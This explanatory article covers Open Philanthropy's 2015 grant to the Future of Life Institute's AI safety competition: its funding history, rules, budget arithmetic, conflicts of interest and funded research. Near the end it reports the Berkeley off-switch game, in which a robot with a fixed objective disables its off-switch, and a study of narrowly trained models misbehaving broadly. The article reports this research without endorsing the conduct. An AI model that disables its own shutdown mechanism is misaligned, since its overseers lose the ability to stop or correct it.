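# Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research

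## The grants competition that Elon Musk's gift started

In August 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small nonprofit in Boston, for AI safety research. The grant expanded a research grants competition that FLI had opened that January with part of a $10 million gift from Elon Musk.

Open Philanthropy, then still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained its decision in a public writeup, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Its staff described the competition as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Because Open Philanthropy was adding money to another donor's round, it had to accept most of the round's terms, so those terms matter for judging the grant.

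### The field in 2014 and 2015

In early 2015, "AI safety research" mostly meant work on a danger that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine far more capable than people might pursue exactly the goal its makers gave it, and that goal might be a bad one. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the worry as harm from the intense pursuit of a precise but flawed goal.

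Two institutes did nearly all of this work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, studied large questions about humanity's long-run prospects, which its staff called macrostrategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley worked on mathematics and formal logic and paid little attention to deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, Dario Amodei (then at Baidu) and Jacob Steinhardt (then a doctoral student at Stanford), favored problems closer to ordinary machine learning, such as how a system could learn what people value or recognize when its own predictions are unreliable. Very few people with expertise in machine learning were working on the dangers of AI at the time.

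Seb Farquhar made the most detailed count of AI safety spending, collecting each organization's budget for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) put the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, of which MIRI accounted for about $0.95 million and FHI for the other $0.8 million. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and a few researchers at companies such as DeepMind took up the subject.

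These totals depend heavily on what is counted. Farquhar included only organizations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) from superintelligent machines. This excludes, for example, a computer scientist who worked on software verification for other reasons, even if the work might prove useful. The industry figures are based on conversations and a loose guess of $300,000 per researcher. Open Philanthropy's report gives somewhat higher numbers for the two institutes, $1,237,557 in contributions to MIRI in 2014 and a budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013, but the MIRI figure measures contributions rather than spending, and FHI also studied risks other than AI. Either way, the field's funding was roughly $2 million a year.

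For the 2015 figure, Farquhar counted money when the work took place and assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing before 2016. FLI's accounts for the year, in *Making a Difference* (2015), show $2.9 million of spending, most of it first installments to the winning teams. If Farquhar had counted that money when FLI paid it out, the 2015 total would have been nearly $6 million. Farquhar's assumption is reasonable, since university bureaucracies take months to pass a grant on to the people who will spend it. But it means that the competition explains almost none of the apparent doubling between 2014 and 2015, because its effect on Farquhar's series begins in 2016.

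### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the pledge

FLI was founded in 2014. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It had almost no paid staff. An unpaid board and volunteers ran it, and it paid outsiders only for jobs they could not do themselves, such as filing legal documents.

The Future of Life Institute's first large undertaking in AI was a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges," held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people came. The organizers kept the press out and forbade anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The program in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows that they mixed their guests deliberately. The scientific organizing committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig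 of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Sessions covered jobs and economic growth, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and law and ethics. Musk spoke on the Sunday afternoon in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman.

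Open Philanthropy staff also attended the conference. The organization had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and did not become independent of GiveWell until June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Its staff had talked informally about AI risk for years. They had begun to ask why mainstream computer scientists took so little interest in the arguments, but paused the inquiry when they heard that a conference on this subject was coming. In March 2015, two months after the conference, they named AI risk a priority cause.

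The conference led to an open letter, which FLI made public on January 11. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By the end of the year it had some 8,600 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial," which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." A longer accompanying document set out research priorities in areas ranging from economics and law to computer security.

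It is hard to judge how much the signatures meant. People could sign the letter without believing in runaway superintelligence, and the words "AI safety" do not occur in it. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they could not tell how many signatories saw themselves as endorsing research on loss of control. They argued that the letter was a reason for concern in either case, because the signatories were either experts who supported such research or people well placed to examine the danger who were failing to do so.

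Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported the pledge on January 15, with Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk agreed with them and was committing $10 million. The letter can hardly have been what first interested him in the subject, since he was already an adviser to CSER and had spoken in San Juan, but it was evidence that respectable researchers might take the money. By Farquhar's count, the sum was nearly six times what the whole field had spent in 2014.

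### The rules

FLI published its call for proposals on January 22, a week after the pledge. In the call, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), it offered about $6 million of Musk's money for projects of up to three years. It held back the other $4 million or so for later rounds, which were to concentrate on whatever areas had proved most successful. (Musk's terms also required FLI to spread the $6 million evenly over three years.)

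FLI offered two kinds of grant. A project grant, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small group of collaborators on focused research. A center grant, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would found an AI policy research center whose work would include forecasting. FLI eventually made one center grant. The center would identify policies that governments or companies might adopt, choose criteria for comparing them, such as whether anyone could verify compliance, and then work out how AI would develop under each policy.

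Reviewers were to judge whether every proposal was "topical" and "impactful." A topical proposal had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. This covered a much wider range of research than the work of MIRI and FHI. FLI's examples of eligible questions included how to prove that a program meets its specification, who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, whether to ban some autonomous weapons, and how a society with little employment could flourish. FLI promised priority to research that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities, but work on a near-term problem could qualify if its solution looked like an important first step toward solving a long-term one. Which near-term proposals received priority would therefore depend largely on how reviewers interpreted "likely to be important first steps." Open Philanthropy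 described the agenda in its report as very broad and open to several interpretations.

"Impactful" meant expected good per dollar. The call lists eight factors, from scientific rigor and the team's qualifications to a grant's possible effect on someone's career. One was the likelihood of success multiplied by its importance, so a project with a one-in-ten chance could outrank a near-certain one if its success would matter more than ten times as much. Another was cost. FLI wanted scientific return "per dollar rather than per proposal," and it later told the finalists by email to expect a much higher success rate for a $250,000 project than for one at the advertised ceiling of $500,000, and a significantly higher rate again at $100,000.

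FLI also wanted to fund research that would otherwise not happen. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be too speculative or too long-term for the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory. Yet it modeled its confidential peer review on the procedures of the major US science agencies, with recognized experts as reviewers. This was in some tension with its aim, because reviewers from established fields bring those fields' standards, and the proposals that conventional funders would reject are the most likely to look weak by those standards. But FLI also hoped to draw established academics into the subject, and they probably would not have applied without a review process they recognized.

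The call gave a rough division of the money among fields, which FLI said it would adjust to the number and quality of the applications:

| Field | Expected share | Share of $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | $3.0 million |
| Policy | 20% | $1.2 million |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | $0.9 million |
| Education | 15% | $0.9 million |

Grantees could spend the money on salaries, relief from teaching, workshops, and modest amounts of travel and equipment. FLI capped overhead, the share a university takes for indirect costs such as buildings and administration, at 15 percent of the grant. FLI told the finalists that the cap was a reason to ask for less, because $250,000 from FLI should pay for as much research as a significantly larger federal grant.

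Musk's money reached the researchers through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, not directly from FLI. The US Internal Revenue Service defines such a fund as a separate account, held by a charity and made up of donors' contributions. Once a donor has given the money, the charity has legal control of it, and the donor or the donor's representative keeps only the right to advise on where it goes. FLI ran the competition and advised the fund on the results, which is why it described the grants in its announcements as "recommended" for funding. Afterwards the researchers sent their progress reports to FLI, while the fund dealt mainly with their universities' grants offices.

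### From 300 applications to 37 awards

The first deadline was March 1, less than six weeks after the call came out. At this stage, FLI asked only for a summary of 300 to 500 words for a project (up to 1,000 for a center), a short draft budget and a curriculum vitae. It did not require earlier publications on the topic because it wanted to encourage people to enter areas new to them.

FLI received about 300 applications. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported on March 30 that applicants had requested about $100 million in total; FLI's annual report later put the figure at $105 million. That is around seventeen times the money on offer, and an average request of about $350,000. The figures show that many researchers would accept money to work on something that fitted the call. They are weaker evidence of interest in safety itself, because the call was broad and a 500-word summary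 takes little effort to write.

Expert reviewers screened the summaries, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter, about 75 applicants, to submit full proposals by May 17. Project applicants could write up to 15 single-spaced pages on the research, and center applicants up to 20. All applicants also had to provide a detailed budget, separate abstracts for specialists and lay readers, a list of the senior staff's other funding, and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially. The review panel met in late June to make the final ranking and decide the allocations, and it could trim budgets. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at FHI, helped FLI administer much of this process.

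FLI announced 37 awards on July 1, the date it had set in January. About one in eight applicants succeeded, including about half of those who reached the second stage. The fund then carried out its checks on the recipients. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists September 1 as the start of the grant period, with one-year grants to end in August 2016 and the longer ones in August 2018. The round took a little over seven months from the first call to the start of the grants.

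The awards totaled about $7 million, $1 million more than FLI had advertised. In the press release for the awards, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) credited the money to both Musk and Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy did not formally make its grant until August.

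## Why Open Philanthropy added money and how it set the amount

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015. In a progress report that month, it ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Staff thought AI might be as dangerous as anything on the list, but Musk had just pledged $10 million, and they could not tell how much useful work would be left for another donor to fund. They decided to stay in close touch with FLI and see what its grant competition left unfunded.

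Open Philanthropy was looking for one "big bet" to make within six months, meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. It was also willing to make smaller grants after relatively light investigation. The grant to the Future of Life Institute was one of these, though it took a substantial amount of one program officer's time.

### From first reading to final sum

That program officer was Howie Lempel, who covered global catastrophic risks and had attended the Puerto Rico conference with Steinhardt. He read the first-round applications with Amodei's help, and other staff looked at some of them. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, according to GiveWell's 2015 writeup, they told FLI that they planned to recommend at least $1 million. They wanted to help FLI plan the second round of review and to show good faith while taking an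 active part in another donor's competition.

In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff recalled first raising the possibility of a grant earlier, near the end of the initial round of review. That was probably in March, because Tegmark reported on March 30 that FLI had already invited its finalists. There were most likely two conversations, one in March about possible money and one in May about a minimum figure. The 2015 writeup supports this reading, since it also mentions that FLI asked for a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's likely contribution before choosing finalists, to decide how many to invite. The prospect of a second donor may therefore have enlarged the second round well before that donor had promised anything.

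During the competition, Open Philanthropy's staff talked to applicants, academic AI researchers and people already working on AI safety. They asked which kinds of research were valuable and how the competition looked from outside, and passed their impressions on to FLI. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for particular proposals. When the panel met in late June to decide the allocations, Open Philanthropy's representatives concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of its grant. They chose $1,186,000 because it would let FLI fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

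This is a sensible way for a second donor to set an amount, because the donor has to consider the last few proposals its money would fund. But the panel had to judge where to draw the line between the strongest proposals and the rest, and FLI had known for weeks to expect at least $1 million. The final sum was only $186,000 more than that. The panel may have drawn the line purely on merit and found that the cost came close to what Open Philanthropy had in mind, or it may have drawn it roughly where it expected the money to run out. Outsiders cannot check which happened, because Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals.

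### Open Philanthropy's first grant on AI risk

Public records indicate that this was Open Philanthropy's first AI-risk grant. It is the only one listed for the second half of 2015 in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which includes the grants its foundation made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures' entries from 2012 to January 2014 are mostly for global health, and none concerns AI. A list of Open Philanthropy's grants posted by the GitHub user riceissa (2017) covers the gap between January 2014 and mid-2015, and it has no earlier AI-risk grant either. The next one on that list is from June 2016, when George Mason University received $277,435, according to Good Ventures, for research on future AI scenarios.

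The FLI grant was large for its time. Good Ventures made only one bigger grant between July and November 2015, $1,186,840 to GiveWell. But later grants were much larger. By March 2017, according to riceissa's list, Open Philanthropy had given about $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and $30 million to OpenAI.

The lack of earlier AI grants helps explain why Open Philanthropy joined a competition that someone else was running. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy said a major reason was its hope that FLI would involve it more in the process if it was a potential funder. The prospect of a grant let staff read the applications, hear experts argue about them and suggest changes to how FLI communicated with applicants, months before they had to decide whether to make one.

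### What staff expected the money to achieve

Open Philanthropy expected to get additional research projects from its money, and it also wanted the first formal competition in the field to succeed.

Open Philanthropy's staff thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of work would matter once AI systems became advanced enough to be dangerous, so they wanted experts from different backgrounds to try different approaches. They favored some topics, such as making an AI system's reasoning visible to people and helping a system recognize unfamiliar situations, but with low confidence. This uncertainty made it easier to rely on the panel and gave them less reason to run their own competition.

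Open Philanthropy staff wanted academics to feel that applying to the competition had been a good use of their time, and feared that rejecting talented applicants would put them off AI safety research altogether. They saw some value in funding one more strong proposal even if the applicant could have found the money elsewhere, because it could help keep that person interested in the subject.

Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 funded projects had ranked too low to be funded with the money available when it decided to contribute. Without those eight, FLI would have funded about 29 of its roughly 75 finalists (39 percent) instead of 37 (49 percent). That was a real improvement for people who had written full proposals, though about half of them still received nothing.

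### Would the added projects have gone unfunded?

Staff thought the additional proposals were very unlikely to get money from this round without the grant. The only other source was Musk's gift, which was capped at $6 million from the outset. Staff considered whether the cap might rise if the proposals were better than expected, and they decided to give only once an increase seemed unlikely.

The main reason to doubt that the cap would have held without Open Philanthropy's grant is the $4 million of Musk's pledge that FLI was keeping for later. FLI could conceivably have asked to use some of it early. It did not, and Kumar still listed that money as held back in the July announcement. But by then Open Philanthropy had filled the gap, so FLI had little reason to ask. That the cap held is therefore only weak evidence that it would have held anyway.

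With less to spend, the panel might also have cut the larger grants, as the Future of Life Institute's rules allowed, and still funded some of the proposals below the bar. Open Philanthropy accepted in 2017 that this was plausible. If so, part of its money went to larger budgets for other teams, and its grant added fewer than eight projects.

Staff made their claim only about the 2015 round. A team that narrowly missed in that round might have won money in a later one, and FLI told finalists by email that it hoped to offer follow-up grants in the near future. Without Open Philanthropy's money, most of the added projects would probably have received nothing from FLI in 2015, but it is less certain that they would never have received anything.

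### The three-year spending rule

The terms of Musk's gift are a stronger reason to think a second donor mattered. FLI had to spend his $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. But applicants could propose projects lasting one, two or three years, and generally asked for about the same amount for each year of a project.

These terms made it practically impossible to spend the whole $6 million if FLI funded any short projects. The grants were all due to start in September 2015, so the first year's $2 million limited how much work could begin. When a one-year project ended, no new project would start and use its share of the budget in the second and third years.

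Suppose, as an invented example, that the panel chose $300,000 worth of one-year projects and used the rest of the first year's money for three-year projects:

| Illustrative use of Musk's money | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year projects | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Three-year projects | $1,700,000 | $1,700,000 | $1,700,000 | $5,100,000 |
| Unspent | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

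FLI would have $600,000 left over even if good proposals remained unfunded. If a second funder paid the $300,000 for the one-year projects, all of Musk's $2 million a year could go to three-year projects, and FLI could fund another $900,000 of them at $300,000 a year. Total spending would rise from $5.4 million to $6.3 million, so $300,000 of flexible money would add $900,000 of research. Without that money, each dollar FLI spent on one-year projects would leave two dollars of Musk's money unspent, and each dollar on two-year projects would leave fifty cents.

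The real gain was probably less than threefold. A threefold gain would have required enough good three-year proposals to use all the freed money, and some of Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 may have gone to long projects, which freed no money. The leftover money might also have been useful in a later round.

FLI could also avoid the problem by spreading a short project over a longer period. A team that wanted $300,000 for one year could instead take $100,000 a year for three years, leaving none of Musk's money unspent. Open Philanthropy looked for projects that could change in this way and suggested the change to the applicants. Many agreed, and some may have received money they would otherwise have missed. Lempel worked on the final budgets, and according to the 2017 review, this work preserved some value across about ten projects.

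Spreading out the payments did not suit every project. A team that needs a full-time researcher for one year cannot easily hire one on a third of the salary, and flexible money was most useful for projects like this. Where it did work, Lempel solved the problem by spending time on it, and in principle FLI could have done the same without the grant.

### Staff's reservations

Staff considered the most significant risk to be that the research would turn out to be useless for AI safety, but they argued that this risk applied to the whole field at the time and not especially to this grant. That gives a funder who has already decided to support AI safety a good reason not to hold the risk against FLI. It doesn't give them a reason to choose AI safety over, for example, biosecurity, where governments already spent large sums on preparation and staff were fairly convinced that they could find useful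 things to do.

Staff also saw some risk that attention to AI safety would lead to counterproductive regulation. They expected this grant and similar work to make such regulation less likely on balance, and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's longer report on AI risk for the argument. Either way, the grant's effect must have been small, because Musk's name and $6 million had already attracted the press.

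Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found other funders. But it thought it far from clear that most would have, and it did not think the benefits to the field depended on whether they would. FLI had asked for research that the usual agencies would not support, but it also wanted established academics, who are generally best able to raise money elsewhere. The more of them FLI attracted, the more likely it was that some of its grants would replace other money.

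Other complaints were about how FLI ran the competition. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible, or whether they were supposed to negotiate the 15 percent overhead cap with their universities, and the pressure to keep budgets low may have driven some strong teams away. Staff thought more planning and a less compressed schedule would have helped. They also considered an all-volunteer organization somewhat risky, although it kept expenses low. For example, FLI had no public relations professional working on the grants, which received a fair amount of press coverage. Open Philanthropy still made five more grants to FLI for general support between 2016 and 2020, totaling $726,000.

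### FLI as fundraiser and partner

Open Philanthropy's dependence on FLI for information was a more awkward problem, because FLI wanted money for the competition. As a partner, FLI had reason to point out the proposals' weaknesses so that Open Philanthropy could give useful advice, but it was also a fundraiser with reason to make the proposals and the review process look good. FLI shared all the proposals and the panel's written reports, but GiveWell reported that staff sometimes felt FLI had not drawn enough attention to certain issues.

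They first noticed this when FLI asked how much they might give, before it chose the finalists. To help them answer, FLI polled its reviewers and gave them an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals. Lempel and his colleagues then read the proposals themselves and found them strong overall, but with significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect.

FLI may not have meant to mislead anyone. Reviewers can be generous, and a proposal may be "high quality" without being very strong. But an inflated count could easily have led to a larger grant, since Open Philanthropy was estimating how many good proposals would go unfunded. It could correct the figure because it had the applications and an adviser who could judge them. A donor who relied on FLI's summary would not have noticed the problem. FLI's staff also reviewed the 2015 writeup before publication, so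 the published criticism may be milder than the private views of Open Philanthropy's staff.

### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy was not entirely independent either. GiveWell's version of the writeup ends by listing personal and professional ties between GiveWell staff and people involved in the competition. Dewey helped run the competition and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts. He was also a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell research analyst who took part in decisions about the grant. By 2016 Dewey was working full-time on AI risk for Open Philanthropy.

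Many of the ties involved applicants:

- Five applicants were or had been employees or research associates of FHI, where Beckstead had worked and was still a research associate.
- Two proposals came from MIRI. Its former executive director now worked for GiveWell, and its current one shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.
- Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, of which Beckstead was a trustee.
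- One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members, and another was a long-time GiveWell donor.

Some of this was hard to avoid in a field with so few people. Open Philanthropy based its amount on the proposals that the panel considered strongest, which offered some protection against favoritism. But the protection was incomplete, because Amodei sat on the panel and Open Philanthropy's representatives paid most attention to the proposals near the cutoff, where a little influence would have mattered most.

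Later versions of the writeup omit the disclosures. The copy on Open Philanthropy's own website makes the same argument in almost the same words, but without the list of relationships. Good Ventures' short summary of the grant, *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, also leaves out the disclosures.

The omission reflects a general change of practice. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organization generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Grant investigators must still report their relationships internally, and the people who approve grants take them into account. Also in August 2017, riceissa marked six of Open Philanthropy's eleven AI-risk grants as "disclosed," including the one to FLI.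 If the label refers to these relationship disclosures, as it appears to, Open Philanthropy had declared ties in more than half of its AI-risk grants up to then.

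## Which projects were funded and what they studied

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report lists every award: 32 project grants totaling $4,756,023, one center grant of $1.5 million to Bostrom at Oxford, and four conference and education grants totaling $448,807. The project grants ranged from $20,000 to $342,727, with a median of about $130,000.

The listed awards add up to $6,704,830, which matches none of FLI's published totals. The annual report gives $7 million in one place and $7.1 million in others. The announcement of July 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, has "about $7 million," and a later program page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, has $6.5 million. FLI does not explain the differences in any of them. The itemized list is the only one that allows comparisons between grants:

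| Use of the money | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research projects | 25 | $4,031,833 | 60% |
| Projects on policy, law, ethics codes, economics and forecasting | 7 | $724,190 | 11% |
| AI policy center | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The split between technical and other projects is a judgment based on their summaries. A few could fit either group, such as Michael Wellman's study of how trading algorithms might destabilize financial markets. Still, computer science clearly got more than the 50 percent FLI had planned for it, and education got less than half of its planned 15 percent.

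### Why the grants were small

FLI had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but ten were below that range and none came close to the top of it. A team that spread the median grant over three years would have had about $43,000 a year, which might support a student but not a senior researcher.

FLI had pushed applicants toward smaller budgets. In an email to the finalists, which GiveWell reprinted, FLI warned that the final reviewers would have an incentive to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It suggested that a team might do better to take a small grant now and use its success to win a follow-up grant later. The email ended, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget."

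This was reasonable advice from a funder that wanted the most research per dollar, but it made the competition less attractive to applicants with other options, because a 15-page proposal takes about as long to write for $100,000 as for $500,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing. They stayed in, but some others withdrew between the rounds, including applicants from leading institutions whose proposals staff considered strong. Open Philanthropy did not have a chance to ask those who withdrew for their reasons.

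Staff thought the budget pressure might also partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Only two projects focused mainly on it. Fuxin Li of Georgia Tech received $121,642 to study when an image-recognition network will be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to study whether deep learning systems could acquire moral concepts the way people do. Together they received 3 percent of the project money. The gap looks bigger now than it did in 2015 because deep learning underlies all of today's leading AI systems. Without seeing the rejected proposals, outsiders can't tell whether deep learning researchers withdrew, were rejected, or never applied.

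### Learning what people want

Open Philanthropy highlighted three projects on value learning, the study of how an AI system can infer people's preferences from what they do or say. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212, and Paul Christiano of Berkeley received $50,000.

Russell started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behavior and infers a reward function that would make that behavior the best choice. A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes. The method has two flaws as a way to make a robot helpful. A robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, but this is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to maximize the person's reward. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as if unobserved. Someone teaching a robot to make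 coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are than to just make coffee efficiently.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Russell co-wrote, turned the problem into a game between a human and a robot. The game consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
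- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, the human learns the true value of θ and the robot does not. In each round, both players see the state, choose actions, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The robot's reward therefore depends on preferences it has to discover. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either.

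In a small example from the paper, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, and it assumes that the human simply makes whatever is worth most on the first turn.

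Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
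| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.10 on the second. More generally, making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips 92θ, and one of each always 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5. Acting like an expert is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even one programmed to assume it is watching an expert.

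Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task, where the robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot estimated the preferences better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. But the "human" in these tests was an algorithm, so the results don't show whether real people teach this way. The theory also describes the best two players could do if they agreed on a strategy beforehand, which the researchers concede is infeasible in reality.

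The game was also hard to solve. The 2016 paper showed how to reduce it to a standard problem with a single decision-maker, but that decision-maker has to choose a complete plan stating what the human would do for every possible θ. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such plans. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. They could then solve larger games, and in the solutions the human again taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

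The Berkeley group applied the same idea to the off-switch. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, described a game in which a robot can either announce its plan and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off, or go ahead without asking. A robot with a fixed objective goes ahead and disables the switch, but one that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to wait. In an invented example, the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5 because the human will stop a bad plan. The argument only works if the human can recognize a bad plan, and the incentive to wait disappears once the robot is certain of the objective, even if that objective is wrong.

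FLI funded only part of this work. The 2016 paper also lists DARPA and three other funders, plus a National Science Foundation fellowship for its first author.

Evans's project dealt with a different problem, which is that people often fail to do what they want. Standard methods of inferring preferences treat such failures as random noise, so they would conclude that a daily smoker who wishes to quit values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people overvalue whatever is immediately available. In a simple version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. A person would prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But they would prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30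 days, which counts for $3.23. They will therefore plan to wait for the larger sum and then change their mind on the thirtieth day.

In the paper's main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. The model infers either that the person acts very randomly or that they slightly preferred the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. In another test, the person chose donuts on two of three trips and on the third took a long detour around the donut store to reach the cafe. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the cafe, while a model without temptation inferred that they preferred donuts.

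Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, a bare majority of 54 percent also thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points. This comparison measures agreement with other observers rather than with what the person really wanted, and Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority. A deeper problem is that the same behavior can fit many combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses. A second group, who saw a single trip and knew nothing else about the person, more often explained it by false beliefs or simple preferences than by temptation.

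Christiano wanted a middle course between having a person approve every decision, which becomes expensive as systems become more capable, and letting a system pursue a goal unsupervised. The system would do what a human operator would have told it to do if the operator had been involved. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's page on the grant, names two difficulties. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator might not be able to judge tasks too complex to reason about unaided. Better prediction would help only with the first, since even a perfect prediction would reproduce the operator's confusion.

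Three other teams, led by Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, received a total of $675,000 to build ethical principles into AI systems more directly. That is slightly more than the $620,000 for value learning. Conitzer's team, for example, wanted to build a system that weighs promises, rights and family roles as well as consequences. It planned to identify the relevant factors using moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning.

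Evans has since moved on from value-learning problems involving grids and donut stores, and now directs a research group called Truthful AI. In September 2025, the recent papers listed on Evans's personal web page, *Owain Evans*, all concerned language models. One was about how training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more broadly.

### Systems that know when they may be wrong

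At least five projects, which received about $961,000 in total, aimed to make AI systems more reliable in unfamiliar situations or more accurate in reporting their uncertainty. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main professional association for AI, received $200,000 to work on what he called "unknown unknowns." A program trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object will normally label any object as one of those thousand, even if nothing like it was in the training data.

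*AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016, later updated by FLI) reports that in his team's early tests, more data could make this problem worse. The team used conformal prediction, a method meant to give a set of possible labels with a known error rate. It worked very well on familiar categories. On new ones, a standard classifier became more confident in its wrong answers as its training data grew. The team saw a similar effect in a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and tested on images from the computer game NetHack.

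The team proposed giving each object an anomaly score and raising an alarm if the score passed a threshold. The threshold is difficult to set without labeled examples of the unfamiliar objects. In 2018 the team presented a method for setting it that needs only an unlabeled sample from the real world and an estimate of how much of that sample is unfamiliar.

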